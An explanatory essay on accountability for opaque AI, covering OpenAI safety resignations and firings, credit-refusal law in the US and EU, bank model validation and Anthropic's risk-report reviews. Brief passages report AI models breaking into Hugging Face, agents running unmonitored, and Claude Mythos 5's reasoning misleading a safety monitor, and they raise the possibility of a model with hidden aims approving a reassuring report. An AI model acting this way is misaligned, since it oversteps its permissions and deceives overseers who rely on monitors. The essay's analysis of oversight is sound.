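Some testimony about deadlines at AI companies comes from David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned after three and a half years and criticised the company in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. He also objected to its practice of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear,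 which he said "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson was in a good position to see how launches affected safety work. But his complaint is about the general pace, and it doesn't show that a deadline caused anyone to ignore a particular warning. OpenAI also doesn't mention a deadline in its account of the GPT-4o decision.

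### Who gets the explanations

Even when engineers can explain a model, the explanation may not leave their team. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Most of the organisations that used explanation tools did so to help engineers debug models, not to inform the people the models affected. The study predates ChatGPT, and firms may use explanations differently now. But if the tools were built for debugging, a board would probably get little out of them.

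Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied three projects that tried to do better, holding 15 interviews with 11 people who worked on them between 2019 and 2022. The projects' systems were the hospital's sepsis model, an Australian tax office's model for predicting who would fall behind on land tax, and a tool that an American conglomerate used to check contractors' safety documents. In each project, data scientists had to learn the business from its experts and then explain the model to them. Early on, this happened mostly in conversation. Explanations generated by the software became more important once people were using the system.

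Go-betweens often helped. At the hospital, a clinical director translated between the doctors and the data scientists, and tried to get them to talk to each other directly. On the tax project, a business architect learned from tax staff what three late payments meant, for example, and told the people training the model.

These conversations sometimes corrected the experts too. The tax office learned that some people who missed payments wrongly thought they were still on a payment plan. It also began emailing taxpayers under 35 instead of posting letters, after which more of them paid on time. At the conglomerate, an early version of the tool exposed mistakes by the expert who had written the criteria for checking documents.

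But an explanation that satisfies the experts isn't necessarily faithful to the model. The tax model combined a neural network, which its data scientist admitted not fully understanding, with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that is easier to inspect. The team could show staff which inputs most influenced the random forest's output. Suppose the forest puts a taxpayer's risk at 40%, the neural network puts it at 90%, and the system averages them to 65%. The forest's inputs and output don't explain why the final score is higher than 40%. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues regard the combined model as far more interpretable than a neural network alone, but the neural network's half of this average would still be unexplained.

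The study shows that firms can move knowledge between engineers and other staff if they work at it. It can't show how often they succeed, because the researchers chose projects that had made an effort to explain their models, and relied mostly on accounts from the people involved. The interviews also focused more on the staff who build and use models than on the executives who approve them.

### What firms and executives say they understand

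Executives who don't understand a model may not know which questions to ask about it or whether the answers make sense. Surveys give a rough idea of how common this is.

The best-known figures for Britain come from a 2024 survey of 118 financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which about a third of firms claimed a "complete understanding" of the AI technologies they used. The two regulators had nothing to sell, but they oversee the firms that answered, which may have made some reluctant to admit ignorance. Each firm also gave one answer for all its AI, so the figures don't show whether the board understood as much as the data scientists. A firm could perhaps completely understand a simple scoring model, but a firm that claimed complete understanding while using a large language model was claiming to know more about that model than its developer does.

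A more recent survey deserves less trust. TechRadar's *Is AI really helping your SMB?*, published in August 2026, reports that 25% of business leaders struggle to explain AI outputs to stakeholders and only 22% can do so easily. The sponsor, Startups.co.uk, is a website for people who run small businesses and benefits from a striking result. TechRadar gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the question. Its headline also changes "struggle to explain" to "can't explain", which loses part of the meaning.

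Both surveys measure how well people think they understand AI. A researcher could test what executives actually understand by showing them a few real decisions, asking which change to the input would have reversed each one, and running the model to check their answers. A firm could run the same test with its own board in an afternoon.

### Speaking up at OpenAI

All these routes depend on staff being willing to report a problem. In October 2026, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, started a public argument about whether its staff were still willing to do so. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in.

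The three gave their side in posts online and in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the company's safety oversight bodies. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him only that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and had put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

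OpenAI disputes this version. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that the violations were repeated and went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns. But *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not disclose the specific violations.

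Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the company's policies and the investigation's findings. Both could be partly right, since an employee can break a rule that the company would not have enforced against someone less troublesome. The dispute is mostly about information that left the company, so it is weak evidence about what happens to warnings inside it. Balesni says he had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, so some of what he knew evidently reached them.

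The letter's warning that the dismissals have made other staff afraid to speak is plausible, even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing people. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell what is still allowed, so the safest course is to say less. But the main evidence for this fear comes from the people who lost their jobs. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a public petition associated with slowing down the development of advanced AI. That suggests many felt able to disagree openly, though signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than reporting a fault in your own manager's project.

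Robinson's resignation doesn't settle the matter either. He called the culture "broken", but Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch's report on his departure didn't link it to the dismissals. News stories are also a poor measure of how freely employees speak, because those who keep quiet don't appear in them. OpenAI could get better evidence by counting how many concerns staff raised each month before and after the dismissals, and how many changed a decision.

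## Who is answerable when nobody inside can explain the model?

A bank still has to answer for a refused loan even if the data scientist's warning never reached its board, or if nobody at the bank understood the model. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here the bank is the actor, and the forum might be a court or a regulator.

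Internal opacity mainly limits an organisation's ability to explain what its model did. A judge can still question a bank about its scoring model and fine the bank. But if she asks why an applicant got a low score, and the bank's witnesses don't know, she has to decide the case without the fact that matters most. If the bank knew its reasons but kept them secret, she could order it to disclose them. An accountability gap exists when someone must answer for a model's effects but nobody can adequately explain them. The gap is rarely total. Even if the bank can't explain individual scores, it may be able to justify using the model, for example by showing that the model makes fewer mistakes than the underwriters did.

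Accountability is different from blame, which is a judgement that someone acted wrongly. It is also different from legal liability, an obligation to pay or accept a penalty, which the law sometimes imposes on people who did nothing wrong. A new head of lending is accountable for the refusals her department sends out on her second day, but it would be unreasonable to blame her for the model. The bank may be liable for a misleading refusal letter even if nobody meant to mislead. An angry applicant may blame the clerk who signed the letter, though the clerk is neither liable nor in charge.

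### Why there might be a gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument that machines can create a gap in moral responsibility. People normally hold someone morally responsible for what a machine does only if that person could control it and foresee roughly how it would behave. But a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, and Matthias thinks it would be unfair to hold either responsible for that behaviour. In his view, society then has to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

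Matthias's argument seems too hasty. Someone who knows she can't predict a machine and uses it on other people anyway has knowingly taken a risk. A driver who shuts her eyes can't foresee which pedestrian she will hit, but nobody would excuse her for that reason. The argument is stronger when the maker and operator had good grounds to trust the machine and it failed in a way no reasonable test would have revealed.

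Responsibility can be hard to assign even when no machine learning is involved. In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He still thought people should judge each official by her own contribution, instead of blaming only the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She added other obstacles to accountability, such as people's habit of blaming the computer and software companies' practice of claiming ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them.

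In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can be wrongly blamed for its failure. That person protects the system and its makers by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its pilots lost control. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors, but Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and then returned control to them in an emergency.

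### Kroll's objection

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that a firm can't escape responsibility by calling its system a black box. People choose a system for some purpose and decide that it is good enough to use. A court or regulator can examine that decision whether or not anyone understands the mechanism. It can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice. Courts hold doctors to a standard of care even though doctors can't foresee how every patient will respond to a treatment, and Kroll would likewise call the use of inadequate technology "malpractice".

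One of Kroll's examples is a credit model that learns to score borrowers by the quality of their clothes. Well-dressed people may have higher incomes on average, so the model could perform quite well in tests. But wearing nice clothes doesn't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could easily borrow a suit. Kroll thinks a competent validator should reject this model, and could do so without tracing how it computes any particular score.

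Kroll goes too far when he writes that a system's mechanisms "can always be examined and explained". Developers can examine the mechanisms of a large language model but mostly can't explain them. His approach also works best for software built to a specification, and a general-purpose language model has no specification for judging loans. The bank could write one for its own use, though, and test the model against it. Kroll's argument about responsibility still holds, because the bank can explain why it chose the model even though it can't explain how the model works.

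Cofone and Strandburg add a reason to be suspicious of that choice. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, but has interests of its own. A company's managers, for instance, may prefer to spend money on bigger offices than on dividends for shareholders. Cofone and Strandburg treat an organisation that makes decisions about people as an agent that should serve the public interest, and they argue that opacity can hide its bias, inefficiency or laziness. They conclude that far less secrecy is justifiable than people commonly assume, because an organisation can disclose different things to different audiences. Cofone suggests, for example, that regulators could receive detailed validation studies while the public gets aggregate performance figures.

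In a principal-agent problem, the agent usually knows more than the principal. Under internal opacity, the agent may not understand the model either, but it still decides how much to find out. A bank, for example, can avoid disclosing a high error rate for self-employed applicants by never measuring it.

### One refused loan

Suppose a self-employed electrician with an irregular income applies to a bank for a £10,000 loan. She would have repaid it, but the model scores her just below the pass mark, and an underwriter confirms the refusal. She complains, and the bank asks everyone involved to explain the decision.

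| Person | What they did | What they can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Noticed that the model was probably too strict with the self-employed, and told her manager | "I reported it. I had no power to change the model." |
| Validator | Put the problem in an appendix | "There were only 310 self-employed borrowers in the test, so I recommended monitoring." |
| Board | Approved the model | "Our summary said it had passed validation." |
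| Underwriter | Confirmed the refusal after 90 seconds | "I could have overridden the score, but nobody told me when to distrust it." |

Matthias's responsibility gap doesn't arise here, because the data scientist had foreseen refusals like this one, even though nobody predicted this particular case. Matthias's argument would apply better if the score had dropped because of a strange combination of details that no sensible test would have covered.

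The problem of many hands fits much better, because each account is fairly reasonable, yet the electrician still has no loan. The underwriter also risks becoming a crumple zone. She made the last decision, so the bank could retrain or discipline her and declare the matter closed. That would be unfair, because she had little time and no information about the model's weakness.

Kroll's questions are more useful to a regulator, who could ask why the bank used the model on self-employed people after testing it on so few of them, and why it didn't send their applications and tax returns to an underwriter. The bank would have no good reply, and the regulator could establish this from the records alone. Cofone and Strandburg's framework helps to explain why nobody at the bank acted quickly. When a bank refuses a good applicant, much of the loss falls on her.

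So the bank can answer for using this model on people like the electrician, but it may be unable to tell her why she was refused or what to change before she applies again. Kroll is sceptical of a right to individual explanations, partly because they distract from unfairness to whole groups. That is a fair point about policy, but it doesn't help the electrician. The remaining gap is narrower than the one Matthias described, and lawmakers have mostly dealt with it by requiring firms to explain their decisions whether or not their staff can.

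### Reasons for refusal in American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal ones. The lender can't merely write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must be factors the lender actually used, but it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. The regulation's official commentary gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to her creditworthiness.

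The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied this duty to complex algorithms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It concluded that lenders may not use such algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is "not a cognizable defense". The CFPB warned in a footnote that explanation tools only approximate a model, so the lender must be able to check the approximation. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) added that lenders using AI can't rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms if the listed reasons aren't the real ones.

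The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn together. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives only general reasons, such as a wish to reduce the burden on firms, and doesn't criticise either circular in particular. It adds that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, argues that lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court.

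The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal didn't change. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the summary of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* doesn't mention refusal notices among the changes. Liput (2026), who runs a risk-management company, writes in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the bureau restated the duty in May 2026 in a "Circular 2026-03". The circular he describes closely resembles the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so he may have confused the two, but lenders would have the duty either way.

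Oversight has weakened, however. The bureau announced in the withdrawal notice that it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require, and pointed to the other federal and state regulators that share its powers. Applicants can still sue, but they cannot easily tell when the reason they were given is false.

The April 2026 amendments also removed a reason for lenders to examine their models. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, they eliminated the "effects test", or disparate impact, from 21 July 2026. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if it didn't intend to discriminate. A lawyer could make that case from refusal rates without explaining any score, so the test worked even for opaque models. Without it, an applicant who suspects discrimination has more need of an explanation,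 which the lender may not have. Neither version helps the electrician, who has to rely on the notice because the Act protects characteristics such as race, sex and age, but not self-employment.

Even an honest notice may be less precise than it looks, because the official commentary accepts several methods of choosing the principal reasons. For example, a lender may compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or with those who only just passed. As with SHAP, the comparison group can change which reason comes first, and the lender may comply with the law with either group.

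### European rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she might not pay. She asked how the agency had assessed her, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025.

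The Court ruled that the agency had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Sending her a complicated formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not meet this duty. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the agency thought a full answer would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

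This is a sensible standard for opaque models, because a bank can meet it by rerunning the model on altered data. But the bank needs the right version of the model and the original inputs. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article by Piernot and Ana Jankov, observes that the organisation with the duty to explain often doesn't hold this evidence, because parts of it belong to software suppliers and cloud providers. The Court had reduced this problem in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that an agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The duty to explain then falls on the agency, which has the model.

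This right covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a firm might try to escape it by having an employee confirm each one. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is harder to avoid in this way because it includes decisions that a person signs off. It covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Someone who believes that such a decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. It will probably have little effect before the rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027.

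Article 86 may also require less than it seems to. The bank could describe the system's role by writing that the model produced a score and an underwriter reviewed it. It is less clear whether the "main elements" include the facts that lowered the score. If they don't, the bank could comply without knowing why the electrician scored badly.

### Named managers in Britain

British financial regulators can also penalise individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulators can penalise her, provided they show that she didn't take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

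The manager therefore has to show that she took reasonable care over a model, but she doesn't have to understand how it works. In a 2018 case that didn't involve AI, TSB Bank moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB got enough assurance from its supplier that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's word that its model is fair could be in a similar position.

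It is much harder to say how much assurance is enough for a model that nobody can explain. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to publish guidance by the end of the year, including on the assurance senior managers need to be confident about AI. The FCA had previously argued that its existing rules were flexible enough. Most respondents to an earlier consultation by the regulators also opposed creating a separate senior manager responsibility for AI, partly because firms use it in so many departments.

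A manager who faces a personal fine should be able to find out what the regulator expects of her. But if the guidance lists documents she should have on file, firms will produce them, and the regulator will find it awkward to penalise a manager who has them all. A better test would be whether she can describe where the model fails and what the firm does about it.

### The nH Predict case

The lawsuit over nH Predict shows how a court can examine the use of a model without examining the model. Families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, and others joined them. They allege that the insurer used the tool's forecasts in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care after hospital stays. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws they relied on. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of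 good faith, concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

The company denies the allegation. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a support tool that helps staff and families plan for a patient's discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators can approve care, but only the company's doctors, who number about 122, can deny it. The company maintains that they never rely on the tool to do so.

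If that is right, the opacity of nH Predict does not excuse any denial, since a doctor made each one and should be able to give her reasons. But a forecast can affect a decision even if the doctor never sees it. The company acknowledges in its memorandum that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's case, and a coordinator who can't approve further care at a review refers the case to a doctor. A shorter forecast could therefore lead to an earlier review and a possible denial sooner. The company adds that coordinators set these dates by their own clinical judgement. But if managers told them to keep stays within 1% of the forecast, as STAT reported, they may not have felt free to do so.

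On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce a large set of internal documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers, among other things:

- records of how staff designed, approved and used nH Predict, and who they were
- whether the company designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions
- what its internal AI Review Board wrote about the tool, and who sat on the board
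- performance reviews and disciplinary records of the coordinators and doctors who made recommendations about care
- the savings on these claims that it expected from buying naviHealth, the company behind the tool

The judge called the AI Review Board's oversight of the tool "directly relevant", rejecting UnitedHealth's argument that the board was irrelevant to a contract dispute. However, the company doesn't have to hand over the tool's source code, data or rules, or the medical guidelines behind it.

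These are almost exactly the documents that Kroll would ask for. Cofone also approves of the order, as an example of disclosure between total secrecy and full exposure. But the judge withheld the source code because she found that it had no bearing on the contract claims, rather than to strike a balance with trade secrets. Those claims depend on who made the decisions. In a case about whether the forecasts were accurate or biased, the plaintiffs might well need the data and rules, so the order doesn't show that courts can generally do without them.

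It also does not show that UnitedHealth broke its promise, a question the court has yet to decide. John Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that the company got an extra 30 days to produce documents because there were so many records, and in May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave it more time. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, the patients' side was still arguing over whether the company could add a new defence. Almost three years after the first complaint, the families had no account that a court had tested.

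### Understanding, avoidance or paperwork?

A strict duty to explain could lead a firm to understand its models, to avoid the ones it can't understand, or to produce explanations that merely look adequate. There is little systematic evidence about which is most common, but examples of each are easy to find.

The American notice duty has influenced how some firms build models. The credit agency Equifax developed NeuroDecision, a neural network that constrains how each input can affect the score. For example, if more missed payments can only lower the score, it is much easier to tell an applicant that her missed payments lowered hers. Equifax sells the product, so its description of the benefits deserves some caution. Still, the notice duty gave Equifax a reason to design for explanation that developers of ordinary chatbots don't have.

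Avoiding opaque models can be a good outcome too. If a simple points table predicts repayment almost as well as a neural network, a bank loses little by using the table. The loss is greater where the opaque model is much more accurate, because the table will refuse some applicants the model would have accepted. A firm can also avoid the duty and keep the model by adding an employee who confirms whatever the model recommends. The employee then counts as the decision-maker in law and takes the blame for the model's mistakes.

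The rule's wording affects whether managers look for problems. A manager who is held responsible only for problems she knew about has a reason not to ask. A rule that treats ignorance as no defence removes that reason, which is why the bureau's withdrawn circulars were valuable. But firms may learn from lawsuits such as the one against UnitedHealth that anything an internal review board writes can end up in front of a judge. A cautious lawyer might then advise the board to write less. Courts could discourage this by treating a missing record as evidence against the firm.

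Paperwork is the cheapest response if nobody checks whether the explanations are true. Suppose accurate reasons would cost a bank £2 million to produce, and the fine for inaccurate ones is £20 million. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the expected fine is only £1 million, so a bank that cares only about money will send out merely plausible reasons. At 20%, the expected fine is £4 million, and the bank will pay for accurate ones.

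A regulator could raise that chance without much expense by taking 200 refusal letters, changing the applicants' data to correct every problem each letter lists, and having the bank rerun the model. Some applicants would still fail for lesser reasons that the bank had legitimately left out. But if correcting the listed problems led to no more approvals than correcting the same number of problems at random, the letters would be close to worthless. The regulator would need supervised access to the model, but nobody would have to explain how the model works.

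## Can an organisation be trusted to check its own models?

A regulator who tests refusal letters can check only a few lenders a year, so organisations have to find most of their models' mistakes themselves. Banks have the most practice at this. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which supervises America's national banks, mentions 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued much fuller guidance, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. In April 2026 they and a third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it with SR 26-2.

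### How a bank checks a model

The main check is validation, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides into three parts.

Conceptual soundness means that the model's design suits its purpose. The validator examines the choice of data and inputs, the assumptions behind them and the tests the developers ran. The validator should reject a model that scores borrowers by their clothes, even if it predicts well.

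Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the loan model gave 2,000 borrowers an average default risk of 5%. The bank would expect about 100 defaults, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about 20. If 130 borrowers defaulted, the model is underestimating the risk.

This comparison leaves out the applicants the bank refused, but the bank can include some of them by lending to a random sample of people just below the pass mark. If 200 of them borrowed £5,000 each, 10% defaulted and the bank lost half of each of those loans, the experiment would cost £50,000, less the interest that the other 180 paid. The bank would then have a decent estimate of how many good applicants it turns away near the pass mark, including self-employed ones if it sampled enough of them.

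Monitoring repeats such checks after launch, because a model's performance can worsen even if the model stays the same. If the bank starts advertising to freelancers and the self-employed share of its applicants rises from 3% to 15%, the model's existing weakness with self-employed people affects five times as large a share of applicants.

These checks are useful only if somebody acts on the results. The regulators call this *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The bank's validator had the expertise to find the problem with self-employed applicants, but she put it in an appendix and nobody changed the model. A board can get a rough idea of whether challenge is effective by asking how many models the validators have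 rejected or changed in the past two years. If they approved all 80 they saw, either the developers are very good or the validators are not challenging them.

Internal auditors separately examine whether the bank's validation is rigorous and whether staff follow its policies. They generally don't validate the models again. For example, an auditor might pick 30 models from the inventory and check whether each had a validation report before its first use and what happened to the report's recommendations. Without knowing how the loan model works, she could discover that its report recommended monitoring self-employed applicants and that nobody had been assigned to do it.

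### What changed in April 2026

The new guidance keeps this basic structure but is less demanding. Canada's bank and insurance regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has instead made its expectations more demanding in Guideline E-23, published in September 2025.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) | Canada's Guideline E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2011 | April 2026 | May 2027 |
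| Aimed at | Banks generally | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | All federally regulated banks and insurers |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Outside its scope | Covered, since "model" includes AI and machine-learning methods |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model | Depends on the model's risk rating |

The American regulators exclude generative AI (models that produce text or images) and agentic AI (models that carry out tasks with some independence) from their guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers the loan model, even if it is a neural network. But if the bank uses a language model to read applicants' tax returns and pass an income figure to the loan model, the guidance doesn't cover the language model, which is probably harder to explain and may misread a return.

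The regulators still expect banks to use their general risk management to decide what controls the excluded tools need. They have a reasonable case for waiting to issue guidance, since detailed advice about language models written in April might have been out of date by Christmas. The OCC said in April that the three agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The agencies would still have to turn the answers into guidance. Canadian banks, by contrast, will have to apply E-23 to language models from May 2027.

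SR 26-2 also states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulations that the agencies adopted in 2021 had already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, and regulators can still act if poor model management breaks a law or makes a bank unsafe. The change may be mostly in tone, but tone matters to a validator who has to persuade a busy manager to delay a launch. She could once cite guidance that recommended a review every year and gave the board of directors explicit duties, but SR 26-2 contains neither provision.

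The change most relevant to opaque models is in the passage on conceptual soundness. The regulators write that reviewing a model's theory may be important for some models, but that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. This is realistic, because a neural network has no theory of lending to review. But tools such as LIME and SHAP often disagree, so a validator who relies on one may approve a model because its explanation sounded sensible. Benchmarking against another model shows where the two disagree but not which is right, and it misses any mistakes they share. Both methods are useful for finding cases that need closer review, but neither is a good substitute for that review.

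### An audit before the launch

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed a fuller process for technology companies in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of them worked at Google. They wanted a company's own auditors to examine a product before its release, when the company can still change or abandon it. Auditors inside a company can also see unfinished models and training data that outsiders can't. The process has five stages:

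1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the product is for, which principles the company has promised to follow and whom the product could harm.
2. Mapping. They work out who built each part and who knows what, and interview those people. They also begin a list of the ways the system could fail and the effects of each failure, a technique from safety engineering.
3. Collecting artefacts. They gather the documents that the developers should have written, such as datasheets and model cards. A missing document can itself be a finding.
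4. Testing. They run their own tests, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the principles from the first stage, and agree with the developers on a plan to reduce the risks. A final report records the evidence and the decisions.

The interviews are probably the most valuable addition to what banks do. An auditor who asked the bank's data scientist about the loan model's weaknesses would have heard her warning directly rather than through three summaries. The process does little about faults that nobody in the company knows of, unless the tests happen to find them.

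The best evidence that the process can work comes from medicine, where Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2022) used an adapted version to audit their own model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays. The model did better than the average of five radiologists, so it would have seemed ready under ordinary testing. The audit found that it made more errors on patients with abnormal bones, such as from Paget's disease, and that its threshold for reporting a fracture no longer worked as intended at another hospital. The researchers reported both problems as barriers to safe use. But they were academics, who get credit for publishing flaws, while company auditors who report one may delay a launch.

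Companies rarely publish internal audits, so it is hard to know how many have used the whole process. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the paper that proposed it, left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over another paper, on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, saying she had broken its code of conduct. The disputes were not about an internal audit, but they could make internal auditors more cautious about how firmly they word their reports.

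### Who writes, reviews and decides at Anthropic

American AI developers have no supervisor that examines their models the way the OCC examines banks' models, so they have mostly designed their own reviews. Anthropic has published more about its arrangements than most. It bases its regular risk reports on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026).

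*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial run in which four named authors argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review, METR wrote an outside one, and Anthropic published both with the report. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version, but Anthropic (2025) explains that the internal reviewers and METR saw the full text and were asked whether the removals were appropriate.

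This arrangement is good because authors don't review their own work, readers know whose judgement they are relying on, and the company can't easily hide an embarrassing passage without two groups of people noticing. But the internal reviewers are still employees, and they review an argument that has already been written. The August 2026 report, for instance, supports its conclusion about misaligned models with eight numbered claims, one of which is that the company has considered enough kinds of threat. A reviewer can challenge each claim but may not notice what is missing from all eight. Nobody spotted that the February report had left out the platforms where contractors used models without working filters.

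In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads the policy as giving several parties a veto over big advances in capability, including the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members own no shares in Anthropic, and it appoints some of the company's directors. He adds that the company can change the policy at any time, so "the central principle is trust". Three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Some revisions are surely improvements, since the company learned a lot that year, but a bank's validator would be uneasy if a model's developers could rewrite the standard between tests.

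The reports contain admissions that an organisation mainly concerned with its image would have left out. According to the headings in thezvi's commentary on the August report, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, and a production training run trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Amodei himself has pointed out the limit of such candour, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

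### A review by Claude

Anthropic added a copy of Claude Mythos 5 as a reviewer for its August report. According to The Next Web, the company gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Claude began by pointing out its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. Mythos 5 was also one of the main models in the report.

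The conflict matters less when Claude reports an error than when it reports none. If Claude points to a Slack message that contradicts a sentence in the draft, staff can check the message themselves. But if Claude finds nothing wrong, that is only weak evidence that the draft is accurate. A model with hidden aims would also approve a reassuring report, and an honest one might share the blind spots of the models it was reviewing. Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors about the attacks on real systems.

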